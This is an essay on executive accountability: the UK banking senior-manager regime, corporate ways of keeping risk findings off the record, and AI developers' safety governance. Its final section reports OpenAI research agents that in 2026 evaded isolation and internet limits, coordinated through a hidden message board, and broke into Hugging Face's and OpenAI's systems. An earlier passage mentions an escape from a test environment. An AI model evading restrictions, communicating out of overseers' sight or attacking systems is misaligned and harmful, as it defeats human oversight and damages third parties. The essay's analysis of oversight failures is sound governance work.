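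Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* describes how the PRA fined Iain Hunter £119,000 after his firm, Wyelands Bank, broke the limits on large exposures and kept poor records. The law firm thinks such cases are gradually clarifying what "reasonable steps" means. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. Staley was at fault for how he handled a warning, unlike Abarca, who had not looked hard enough for one.

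AI companies also rely on contractors' assurances. Anthropic and its contractor had a misunderstanding about an internet connection. A regulator applying the banking standard would ask whether anyone at Anthropic had checked the connection or just accepted what the contractor said. After one escape from a test environment, the regulator would expect more checking than before.

### What bankers and supervisors reported

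A single fine is weak evidence of how thousands of other managers behave. The broadest evidence is the survey in the PRA's evaluation. Early in 2020 the PRA invited 140 banks and insurers to take part, and 120 did. Of the senior managers who responded, 94% thought the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better, as did 96% of the departments responsible for running it.

Even if none of the 20 firms that did not reply had seen any improvement, the overall share would still be about four in five. A bigger worry is whether the respondents were frank. They were answering their own regulator, and the PRA itself advised some caution about the survey for that reason. They were also partly assessing their own work, because the survey went to the manager who oversaw the regime's introduction and the team that carried it out. Respondents were a little less positive about changes close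 to them, with 83% of the senior managers seeing an improvement in how they and their immediate colleagues worked.

The Banking Standards Board, an independent body, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees' views are more convincing evidence than senior leaders' assessments of themselves. But the rise may not be entirely due to the regime, because the survey covered a wider group of employees over time and many banks had started trying to change their cultures before the regime arrived.

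None of these questions measured whether managers looked harder for bad news. The closest evidence is what firms said the regime had improved. Of those that answered, 94% saw better handovers between managers, but only 61% saw better reporting of misconduct and 47% better whistleblowing procedures. The regime seems to have done more to clarify who holds each responsibility than to bring problems to that person's attention. But a bank that already had good whistleblowing procedures would have had less to improve.

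Half of the firms thought the regime had made the industry more risk-averse. Parliament presumably wanted some of this caution, given the risks banks had taken before 2008. But some firms attributed it partly to uncertainty about what they had to document, which suggests their managers were protecting themselves as well as their banks. TSB's identical statements are a good example of paperwork that everyone can sign but that gives the board little information.

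The disciplinary figures are harder to interpret. Banks had to notify the PRA when they formally warned, suspended or dismissed someone, or cut their pay, for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years the PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers. There were about 7,850 senior management functions (some people held more than one), so the PRA received roughly one notification a year for every 2,200 functions. It called the number modest. Senior managers may have behaved well, or banks may have let them leave quietly or disciplined them without reporting it.

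Firms were more willing to adjust pay. Between 2014 and 2018 they reported cutting a responsible person's bonus or other variable pay after nearly 400 serious events. But the pay rules are older than the regime, and the PRA could not tell whether the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, and the enforcement cases so far had mainly concerned breaches of older standards.

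An earlier review, the FCA's 2019 *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*, helps to explain why so few breaches came to light. Many firms could not say what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. FCA staff interviewed 45 people at 15 banks and building societies and also spoke to trade associations and regulators, but did not check the answers against documents.

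The senior managers in those interviews knew what they were accountable for, but many were unsure what counted as "reasonable steps". They were reluctant to describe good practice and wanted more guidance. The FCA answered that it could not write a complete list of reasonable steps and that a list would not help, because it wanted managers to do whatever they reasonably could to prevent misconduct. This fits the experiments on process accountability, in which people thought hardest when they did not know what their evaluators would approve of. A list would reassure conscientious managers, but others could use it to work out the least they had to do.

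Some firms also told the FCA that there had been a culture of fear in the regime's early days, but that it had largely gone by 2019. They had tightened their checks on new products, which may have made them more cautious about innovation. The FCA did not see this as a bad result if firms got the balance right.

Australia introduced a similar law, the Banking Executive Accountability Regime, for its largest banks in July 2018. Its effects are hard to separate from those of a royal commission that was publicly questioning bankers about their industry's misconduct that year. The questioning would have made many executives more careful under any law.

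The British evaluations also can't establish what the regime caused, because neither compared banks with similar firms outside it. A better study could compare misconduct at banks, which joined in 2016, with misconduct at investment firms and brokers that joined in late 2019. The comparison would be imperfect because banks also had to separate their retail business from riskier activities during those years, but it would still be more informative than asking managers whether they had improved.

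### Lighter rules after ten years

In July 2025 the government and the regulators began consulting on how to reduce the regime's burden on firms, which they aim to halve. The first changes, which the FCA (2026) announced in April, are mostly administrative. For example, a firm with an unexpected senior-manager vacancy now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, whereas previously it had to obtain approval within that time.

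Larger changes need an Act of Parliament. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes letting firms fill some senior roles by doing their own checks and then notifying the regulator, without waiting for approval. People in those roles would keep the same duties. Lawyers have warned that the notification route could let in unsuitable managers, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The government would also repeal the detailed statutory requirements for statements of responsibilities and for reporting breaches of the conduct rules, and let the regulators decide what to require.

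In October 2026 the regulators opened a second round of consultations, in which they proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people below the senior managers (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). The FCA estimates that the proposals could save firms £229.9 million a year.

All these plans keep the named senior manager and the reasonable-steps standard. Several firms told the government that the certificates had become a formality, so losing them may do little harm. Weaker reporting of breaches would be a greater loss, because the reports are one of the few ways to learn whether banks discipline their senior managers, though firms complained that they did not know how the regulators used them.

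Several firms also told the government that individual accountability puts off foreign candidates, particularly Americans. A country that wanted to apply a similar regime to AI companies might hear this objection often, because so many leading developers are American.

### AI inside the banks

The regime already covers banks' use of AI, although it has no dedicated AI role. The head of operations answers for technology, and the head of lending answers for lending whether a person or a model makes the decisions. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, reviewed these arrangements in a report on AI in retail finance, summarised in the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). He did not recommend a new senior-manager role for AI, and no respondents wanted to change the accountability model, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for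 AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026).

An executive dedicated to AI risk could notice the same fault in several departments. But the role would also let the head of lending blame someone else when an AI model treated borrowers unfairly, even though she is the one who knows what a bad loan decision looks like. For a bank, leaving responsibility with the people who use the models seems sensible. The argument for naming one person is stronger at a frontier developer, because the risky model is its main product.

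The Mills Review described the regime as robust where AI supports human decisions, but called for the FCA to clarify how it applies as systems act with greater autonomy (see also Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI*, 2026). It suggested that firms monitor results continuously rather than rely on a one-off test.

Suppose that in March a bank tests an AI agent that decides on overdrafts. The supplier updates the underlying model in June, and by August the agent is rejecting customers it should accept. The March test might have been enough for software that never changed, but it is a poor defence for a manager who knew the supplier would keep updating the model. Continuous monitoring would probably reveal the problem within days. It would also create a record, and a manager who left the reports unread would find it harder to defend herself than Abarca did.

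In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need about their firms' AI. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed in October with examples of good and poor practice. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought it shed little light on what the regulator expects (Rundle 2026, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). Senior managers made a similar complaint about "reasonable steps" in 2019.

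New legislation is unlikely to settle the matter soon. An FCA official said in October that the regulator would not ask for new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect tougher supervision and enforcement instead, because the FCA has found failings at more than 200 firms. Enforcement cases could clarify the standard, as Abarca's did for outsourcing, but managers would get that guidance only after someone else had failed.

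The regime does not cover the executives of the company that trained the model, unless that company is a financial firm. A bank's senior manager has to choose a model carefully and monitor it, but she cannot order its developer to run a dangerous-capability evaluation. She can ask for the results of any evaluation the developer has run, and after the TSB case she would be unwise to accept a letter that only expresses the developer's confidence.

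### What AI companies don't have

A government that applied this regime to frontier AI developers would lack some of the powers that support it in banking. A bank needs authorisation to take deposits, its most senior managers need approval, and regulators can withdraw both. Even a modest fine is more alarming as a result, because a worse finding could end a banker's career. In Britain and the United States, a company needs no general licence to train an AI model. A safety officer who had avoided every test that might reveal a problem could move to the same job at another developer, which, unlike a bank, would have no duty to ask for six years of references.

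Banks also have supervisors who follow them for many years and can ask who is responsible for a risk before it causes harm. The PRA had warned TSB's managers, including Abarca, that the bank might be more vulnerable to disruption than its better-established rivals. Supervision did not prevent the failure, but the warning made it harder for Abarca to say that nobody had raised the risk. Outside evaluators of AI models, by contrast, often see only what the developer agrees to show them.

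Regulators could also compare Abarca's conduct with established ways of managing a supplier and moving a bank's computer systems. TSB had its own written principles for the migration and departed from some of them to keep to its timetable. Developers agree much less about how to test an AI model. Even after a model fails a hundred times to break into a network, experts can disagree about whether it would have succeeded with better tools or instructions. An officer could therefore find a respected expert to defend skipping that test as uninformative, and could probably find one to call a weak version adequate.

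A regulator could avoid some of these arguments by holding the officer to her company's published testing plan. She would then have to justify any test she dropped to meet a launch date, even if experts disagreed about the ideal test. But her company would have a reason to publish a less demanding plan next time.

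## How companies keep risk information off the record

A regulator can hold an officer to her company's testing plan only if the results are recorded where an outsider can read them. A company can follow a demanding plan and still leave very little on file. Sometimes its managers intend this, and sometimes they are just following old advice to be careful what they write. Car makers, technology companies and social networks have all used similar methods to keep risk information off the record. Some methods keep the officer from learning about a danger, while others make it hard to prove that she knew.

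### Tests that leave nothing to find

The most thorough way to keep a risk off the record is not to test for it, although this fails if a rule punishes companies for skipping the test. Companies can usually give a respectable reason for stopping. In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, found in a study with the survey firm Nielsen that people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Court filings made public in November 2025 accuse the company of ending the project instead of following it up. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. That may be true, but a company that wanted the answer could have run a better study.

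A narrow test attracts less suspicion because it produces a report. The officer might ask a contractor whether her model can break into one well-maintained network in ten attempts. The model fails and the report is accurate, but many hospitals run old software that would be much easier to attack. This method fails when someone else runs a broader test or a criminal uses the model against weaker networks. The contract also records what the officer asked for, and the contractor may remember what she asked it to leave out.

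### Meetings without notes

If a test does produce a bad result, staff can report it aloud instead of in writing. In 2014 General Motors recalled millions of cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The company's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why it had taken more than a decade to act. Some employees told his team they took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want them to, though none could name a lawyer who had said so.

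Some companies discuss risks in meetings instead of writing them down. Like the rule that staff may warn the accountable executive only in person, this makes it harder to prove what people knew, though they still know it. It also leaves the company without a record of the problem, so an engineer who takes over an investigation three years later can't read what her predecessor said.

Courts may also draw conclusions from missing records. Google deleted internal chats after 24 hours by default, even while it had a legal duty to preserve evidence. In an antitrust case brought by the games company Epic, the judge told jurors in 2023 that they could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google, and Epic won. In a separate case about Google's search engine in 2024, Judge Amit Mehta said he was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". He imposed no penalty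 for it because he had already ruled against Google on other evidence. Neither case was about safety, but Google is also a frontier AI developer, and an outsider investigating one of its models might look for the same kinds of message.

### A milder warning at every level

A 2008 presentation at GM told employees to avoid 69 words and phrases in writing. Some, like "death trap", would look terrible in court. But the list also included "defect", for which the presentation suggested "does not perform to design". A busy executive could easily read that phrase without realising that the car was dangerous, even though an engineer might have thought the change of wording harmless.

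Warnings can weaken even if nobody wants to hide anything. In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers summarised the risk for NASA managers on a slide with a fairly reassuring title, and mentioned in the last lines that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the test data. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The accident investigators observed that explanations and supporting information tend to drop out as analysis moves up a hierarchy.

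Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that a model will escape from its test environment. Three managers pass the warning on, and each lowers the figure by a third because they think the person before them was too pessimistic. The accountable executive hears 18%. None of the managers has lied, and all can say they escalated the warning. At 18%, the executive probably does not have the awareness of a high probability that American courts require for wilful blindness. She loses this protection if the engineer's original message reaches her, so a company that wants her to know could send it to her with the managers' comments.

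### Two security chiefs

Chief information security officers (CISOs) are probably the closest existing comparison to an accountable executive for AI. They look for weaknesses in their own company's systems and have to decide what to write down about those weaknesses. Since 2020, American authorities have brought cases against two CISOs personally.

Joe Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating a data breach at the company. He testified to the FTC about Uber's security. In October 2016 hackers got in by a similar route and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. According to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting flaws. In return they signed a confidentiality agreement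 that Sullivan had helped to draft. It presented the hack as research and did not mention the download. Sullivan told the chief executive about the agreement but did not tell the general counsel, and he approved new statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had not downloaded anything. The new chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

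A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to ITPro's *Threat of personal liability has CISOs sweating*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear it in June 2026, according to its *Order List* (2026).

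To convict Sullivan of concealing a felony, prosecutors had to show that he had "full knowledge" of it. He argued that he believed the agreement with the hackers made their access lawful after the fact. The judges replied that an agreement meant to do that would have described the incident accurately. The agreement's false description of the breach therefore helped prove that he knew it was a crime. Sullivan could not have committed this offence if nobody had told him about the hack, which gives other CISOs a reason to prefer not to hear about one. But he was convicted for what he did after he heard, and he could have avoided that by telling the FTC.

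Tim Brown's case at SolarWinds worried his profession more, because the evidence against him included frank internal assessments. In 2020 it emerged that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds software that thousands of organisations used. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, sued the company and Brown in October 2023. The SEC contrasted the security statement on SolarWinds' website with presentations and messages in which Brown and his colleagues had described serious weaknesses.

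A company can close a gap between its public and private statements by making the public ones more accurate or, often more easily, by making the private ones less candid. IT Brew's *CISOs and former CISOs getting liability chills* (2024) reports that thirty individuals and organisations, including many former CISOs, supported SolarWinds in a brief that cited the threat of personal liability. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the case would discourage security chiefs from documenting vulnerabilities.

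In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims but let a fraud claim about the website statement continue. In July 2025 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle in principle. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, which prevents it from bringing the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says it did so "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) points out that the SEC did not explain what had changed since July. Brown paid no penalty, but he had spent two years as a defendant, and no court decided whether the remaining claim against him was sound.

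In 2021, the SEC charged First American Financial, which provides services for property sales, but no individuals, according to Proteus Cyber's *What the SEC’s Investigation of SolarWinds Means for CISOs and Cybersecurity Disclosures*. An internal report had identified a vulnerability in one of the company's applications before the company suffered a security incident, but the SEC found that senior executives had not known about the report when the company made its public disclosure. The case differs from Brown's in too many ways to show that ignorance protected the executives. A cautious CISO who compared the two might still conclude that it is safer if a report stays one level below her.

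### What security chiefs say they changed

In Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026), 78% of 650 chief information security officers were concerned about their own liability, up from 56% a year earlier. According to Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), the survey ran in July and August 2025, before the SEC dropped its case against Brown, so the figure might be lower now.

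Surveys provide less evidence about what CISOs write down. The cloud company Fastly found that 93% of organisations had changed their policies in the previous year because of concerns about CISOs' liability, according to ITPro's *How enterprises are adapting to personal liability rules*. Holland & Knight's *In the Headlines* (2025) reports on what appears to be the same survey, of 1,800 IT leaders. In it, 38% reported closer scrutiny of security disclosure documents and 38% reported more legal support for security staff. Closer scrutiny could make the documents more accurate, or it could just make them vaguer.

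Gartner's *How are U.S. CISOs Addressing Liability Risk?* asked 100 members of its online community how they protected themselves. The most common answer, from 60%, was to document clearly who does what in an incident. Such a record can protect a CISO without describing the company's weaknesses. Another 27% left it to a different department, such as legal or compliance, to decide when a breach had officially occurred. These CISOs are still accountable for security, but they no longer make the decision that could get them into trouble.

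The security firm BlackFog paid for a survey of 400 IT security decision makers in Britain and the United States in July 2024. About a third thought the trend of prosecuting individuals put security leaders in a "no-win" position, suffering inside the company if they report failings and facing prosecution if they don't. According to BlackFog's *Personal Liability Concerns Impact 70% of Cybersecurity Leaders* (2024), 49% thought the possibility of prosecution would improve accountability and transparency, but only 10% said it had brought more money for security.

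Splunk, Fastly and BlackFog sell security products, so they benefit if CISOs are anxious. More importantly, none of the published figures shows how many CISOs have left a known weakness out of a report, and few would admit it if asked. After the SEC sued Brown, IANS Research's *CISO SEC Incident Risk* (2023) recommended keeping a detailed register of risks, including whom the CISO had told and what they decided. It also suggested a course in "careful communications" and warned that even an informal message might be read aloud in court. A CISO who follows this advice will probably keep a better formal record but send fewer of the quick, blunt messages in which people often first mention a problem.

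### Investigations run by lawyers

Companies can also put a lawyer in charge of investigating a risk, because legal privilege lets them withhold some communications with lawyers from courts and opponents. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, and a related rule, the work-product doctrine, covers material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so an engineer can't refuse to say what a model did just because she told the company's lawyer.

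*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) provides the best evidence of how this affects safety work. It draws on interviews with people involved in responding to data breaches, including companies' security teams, breach lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and insurance brokers, according to Mondaq's piece of the same name. After a breach, the lawyer typically hires the forensic firm so that its work looks like part of the legal advice. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and limited who at the company could see the findings. Increasingly, they asked for no written report.

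The lawyers had a reason for each of these instructions. In 2021, a federal judge in Washington ruled that the law firm Clark Hill had to hand over a report on a cyberattack against it. He found that the firm's real aim in hiring the investigators was to get cybersecurity expertise, not legal advice (Alston & Bird, 2021). The report contained detailed security recommendations, and Clark Hill had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI. A report that helps engineers repair a system is therefore harder to keep privileged than one that only lawyers read.

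*Privilege Under Fire*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, advises companies to document the legal purpose of an investigation and limit the report to people who need it for legal decisions. Otherwise, the report may become "the plaintiff's roadmap". This restriction can also keep the report from engineers who need it to prevent the next breach.

Lawyers also influenced assessments made before anything had gone wrong. According to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, some lawyers told the researchers that they tried to prevent risk reports that showed glaring vulnerabilities, for example with red labels. The interviews don't show how common this is or how many later breaches it caused. Security staff may be biased against lawyers, but the lawyers' accounts of their own conduct are harder to dismiss.

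Insurers could give companies a reason to record risk information. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, suggest that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before they settle major claims over AI incidents. If its insurer required a report, a company would have to produce one to be paid, even though its lawyer might prefer that it not be written. However, the insurer would see the report only after the incident.

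### Meta's research on young users

In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former Meta researchers had given Congress documents about the company's virtual-reality products. The researchers alleged that lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on harm to children. They said these practices had tightened after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research about teenagers on Instagram in 2021. One document advised staff to consider doing sensitive research under attorney-client privilege.

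Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, said he attended an interview in Germany in which a teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother in virtual reality. He said his boss ordered the recording and the written record deleted. Another former researcher, Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that she could not say what share of children were harmed because Meta had not let her do the research. If the allegations are accurate, Meta's staff combined several of these methods, which would have left the company's leaders with fewer findings to answer for.

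Meta rejected this account, saying the researchers had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in the division that makes these products. It added that privacy law could require it to delete data about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent. The number of approved studies shows that Meta did not stop such research altogether, but not whether the lawyers approved the studies most likely to find serious harm.

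A ruling the following month concerned different documents, about the effects of Meta's platforms on teenagers' mental health. The District of Columbia had sued Meta and wanted to see messages about advice Meta's lawyers had given to researchers, but Meta claimed privilege. Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege when a client uses a lawyer's services to further a crime or fraud. She found evidence that the lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings to reduce the company's liability. Meta replied that these were routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

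The judge decided that the messages were not privileged, which requires much less evidence than finding that Meta had committed fraud. Even so, the ruling shows a weakness in relying on lawyers to keep findings secret. If a lawyer goes beyond advising on the consequences of a finding and starts changing it, the advice itself may become evidence. An AI company's lawyer can tell the safety officer how a bad test result affects the company's liability, but asking her team to cut the result from its slides would be risky.

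Haugen's leak also gave companies a reason to do less research, since a company that had never studied a harm had no findings to leak. Facebook had studied whether Instagram made teenagers feel worse about their bodies, and it faced hearings and lawsuits that drew heavily on its own findings.

### What the Pinto case proved

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that AI developers will tend to suppress records of danger unless the law requires those records. They quote a legal guide warning companies that an engineer's email to his supervisor about a possible design flaw may implicate the company "when a lawsuit arises". They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, which Ford lost after its internal communications about a risk came out in court.

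In 1972 a new Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, was hit from behind by another car, and caught fire. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the result in 1981.

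A 1973 Ford memo compared the $137 million cost of safety improvements with $49.5 million for the deaths, injuries and burned vehicles they would prevent, valuing each life at $200,000. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, showed in a 1991 article that people had misunderstood the memo. In the best-known version of the story, Ford calculated that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than fixing the Pinto. The memo was about fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and it covered all American cars and light trucks. Ford had written it for the federal safety regulator and used the regulator's own figure for the value of a life. The judge in Grimshaw's trial did not let the jury see the memo.

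The jury did see other damaging records. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture at fairly low speeds, and a different internal document recommended delaying a fix for several years to save about $21 million. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash-test programme, testified that senior management had gone ahead knowing of the danger. So Casper and colleagues are right that internal evidence hurt Ford, although Ford's most famous memo did not. Writing less would not have kept all of this evidence from the jury, because Copp could still have testified from memory.

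The award in Grimshaw gives a rough idea of how much Ford's knowledge of the danger cost it. The compensation of about $2.5 million did not depend on what Ford's managers knew, but the punitive damages did, and they raised the total to $6 million. A car maker that never ran crash tests might also have faced punitive damages, since jurors could see the lack of testing as contempt for its customers, but they would have had no test results to compare with the decision to sell.

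Later research suggests that executives are right to worry about putting such comparisons in writing. In mock-jury experiments published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi found that people tended to punish a company more if it had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. Placing a higher value on each life, which should lead a company to spend more on safety, could even increase the damages. An AI officer who writes down that a six-week delay would reduce the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, and then decides against the delay, gives a future jury simple evidence that the company believed it could halve the risk and chose not to.

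Casper and colleagues would therefore require developers to assess risks, document them, show regulators the documents and publish redacted versions. They would also let courts compare a company's documentation with its competitors'. If every developer had to keep a record, keeping an honest one would no longer put a company at a disadvantage, and an unusually thin one would look suspicious. But compulsory records can be nearly empty. TSB's executives all signed the statements that the board required, and the directors learned very little from them.

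### When privilege helps people speak

The case for privilege is that people will tell a lawyer things they would not otherwise say. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug company's general counsel had sent managers a confidential questionnaire about suspected payments to foreign officials. The Supreme Court held that their answers were privileged. The justices reasoned that a company's lawyers can't advise it properly without learning the facts from its employees, and that employees and companies will be less forthcoming if opponents can read everything they say. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* adds that plaintiffs and regulators take candid remarks out of context.

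Legal privilege could matter a good deal in AI. Suppose an engineer realises that he left a test machine connected to the internet and that a model may have used the connection. He might keep quiet if anyone who sues could obtain his account, but talk to a lawyer who promised confidentiality. The privilege would belong to the company, which could later waive it, so he should not rely on it to protect himself. If the lawyer tells the safety officer the same afternoon, the officer can disconnect the machine. An investigation without privilege might have produced a report that was easier for outsiders to obtain, but later or with less in it.

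In the earlier model, the officer avoids even a free report when the penalty for knowing is much higher than the penalty for not knowing. If privilege were perfect, no court could prove that she had read the report, so she could safely read it. But she would also have little legal reason to act on it, because she would no longer face the penalty for knowing. Whether she fixed the problem would depend on her conscience, her colleagues and what an accident would cost the company.

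In the breach investigations, privilege may have made employees more willing to talk to the investigators, but lawyers often gave up the benefit of that candour because the people who could repair the systems did not necessarily hear what the employees said. An AI company could instead have its engineers write a factual report on every serious incident, with recommendations, and have its lawyers write separate advice about liability. Only the advice would be privileged. That would preserve some of the candour, but the engineers' report would be available to anyone who later sued, so many companies would probably write one only if a law or an insurer required it.

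## What AI companies do with internal warnings

In August 2026, OpenAI published a report on how its models had broken into Hugging Face's computers the month before. According to the report, some of the company's staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI also had written rules about who should be told about a dangerous model and who should decide what to do about it. The rules and the report together are probably the best public evidence of what happens to a warning inside an AI company.

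### Who hears about a dangerous model

Anthropic comes closest to naming an accountable executive. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer and letting staff report possible breaches of the policy to that officer anonymously. The officer and the chief executive received the results of dangerous-capability evaluations and decided together whether a model needed stronger safeguards, and the company shared their decision with its board. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. As a co-founder, he can probably stop a release, which a compliance manager might not be able to do. But he also owns part of the company and helps build the models he has to judge, so he would lose more from a delay than an outsider would.

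The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. The company describes its governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones, but it now promises less about safety itself. It previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has become too dangerous.

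Both points are reasonable, but they make it harder for a regulator to show that the officer has broken the policy, because the company's published testing plan is flexible. In return for this flexibility, Anthropic now publishes "Risk Reports" that explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and it aims to have independent experts review them. Those reviewers might ask about an important test that an officer had skipped.

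OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, divides responsibility for dangerous models among three groups. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, top leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. This makes it clear that leadership has the final say. But after a disaster, the advisers could say that they had only advised, the leaders that they had relied on experts, and the directors that nobody had brought the problem to them. This arrangement resembles the accountability firewall that British politicians described.

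In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a chapter on who is responsible for managing risk and a section on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. So OpenAI had at least thought about these questions before the break-in. In August it dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The change may have brought the risk specialists closer to the engineers who train the models, but it also removed a team whose main job was to raise uncomfortable questions about risk.

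Other developers have been vaguer. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind assigned internal councils to approve a plan when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Meta left decisions to senior leaders without naming them in its framework. xAI, now part of SpaceX, said that it intended to designate "risk owners" for the risks it identified, but did not tell the public who they would be. None of these three frameworks made clear when the company's board would hear about a bad result.

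None of the five companies appears to have published a penalty for an executive who ignores a dangerous finding. OpenAI promised in its 2025 framework to take appropriate corrective action if someone violated it, which could mean anything from a reprimand to dismissal. California can now fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework, but the company pays the fine. The executive therefore faces little personal risk beyond the consequences a disaster would have for her anyway.

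### Raising a concern

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for the threat to people's shares, writing that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then published company documents that carried his signature and gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. He may well have been telling the truth, since people sign long documents without reading every clause, but either way he had conceded that someone in his job should have known.

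OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the promise. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

Companies have since improved their channels. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised policy on reporting breaches of its scaling policy and protecting the people who report them. It added ways to report, and it lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. Informal questions are a good way to learn about weak suspicions, because an engineer who is only 30% sure that something is wrong may not want to accuse anybody.

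A channel for reporting policy breaches is designed to catch people who break rules. An engineer who notices a model behaving strangely may not think to use a whistleblowing form, because she hasn't caught a colleague breaking a rule. Her observation belongs in an ordinary incident report. At OpenAI, the most important early warnings seem to have been observations like hers.

### Six weeks at OpenAI

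In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction. In many runs, the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways around both restrictions and began leaving each other messages on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's research systems. The table is based on the company's technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

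| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Used the message board and reached the internet | An internal team saw both |
| June 27 | Scanned the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and found the message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
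| July 4–6 | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | Responders found that the service had been taken over, shut it down and fixed the weakness they knew about. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board |
| July 7–8 | Rebuilt the message board and reached the internet again | Staff had restarted the cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected its agents to the attack |
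| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted it, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19–20 | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | Another alert led staff to connect the agents to Hugging Face. They stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face |

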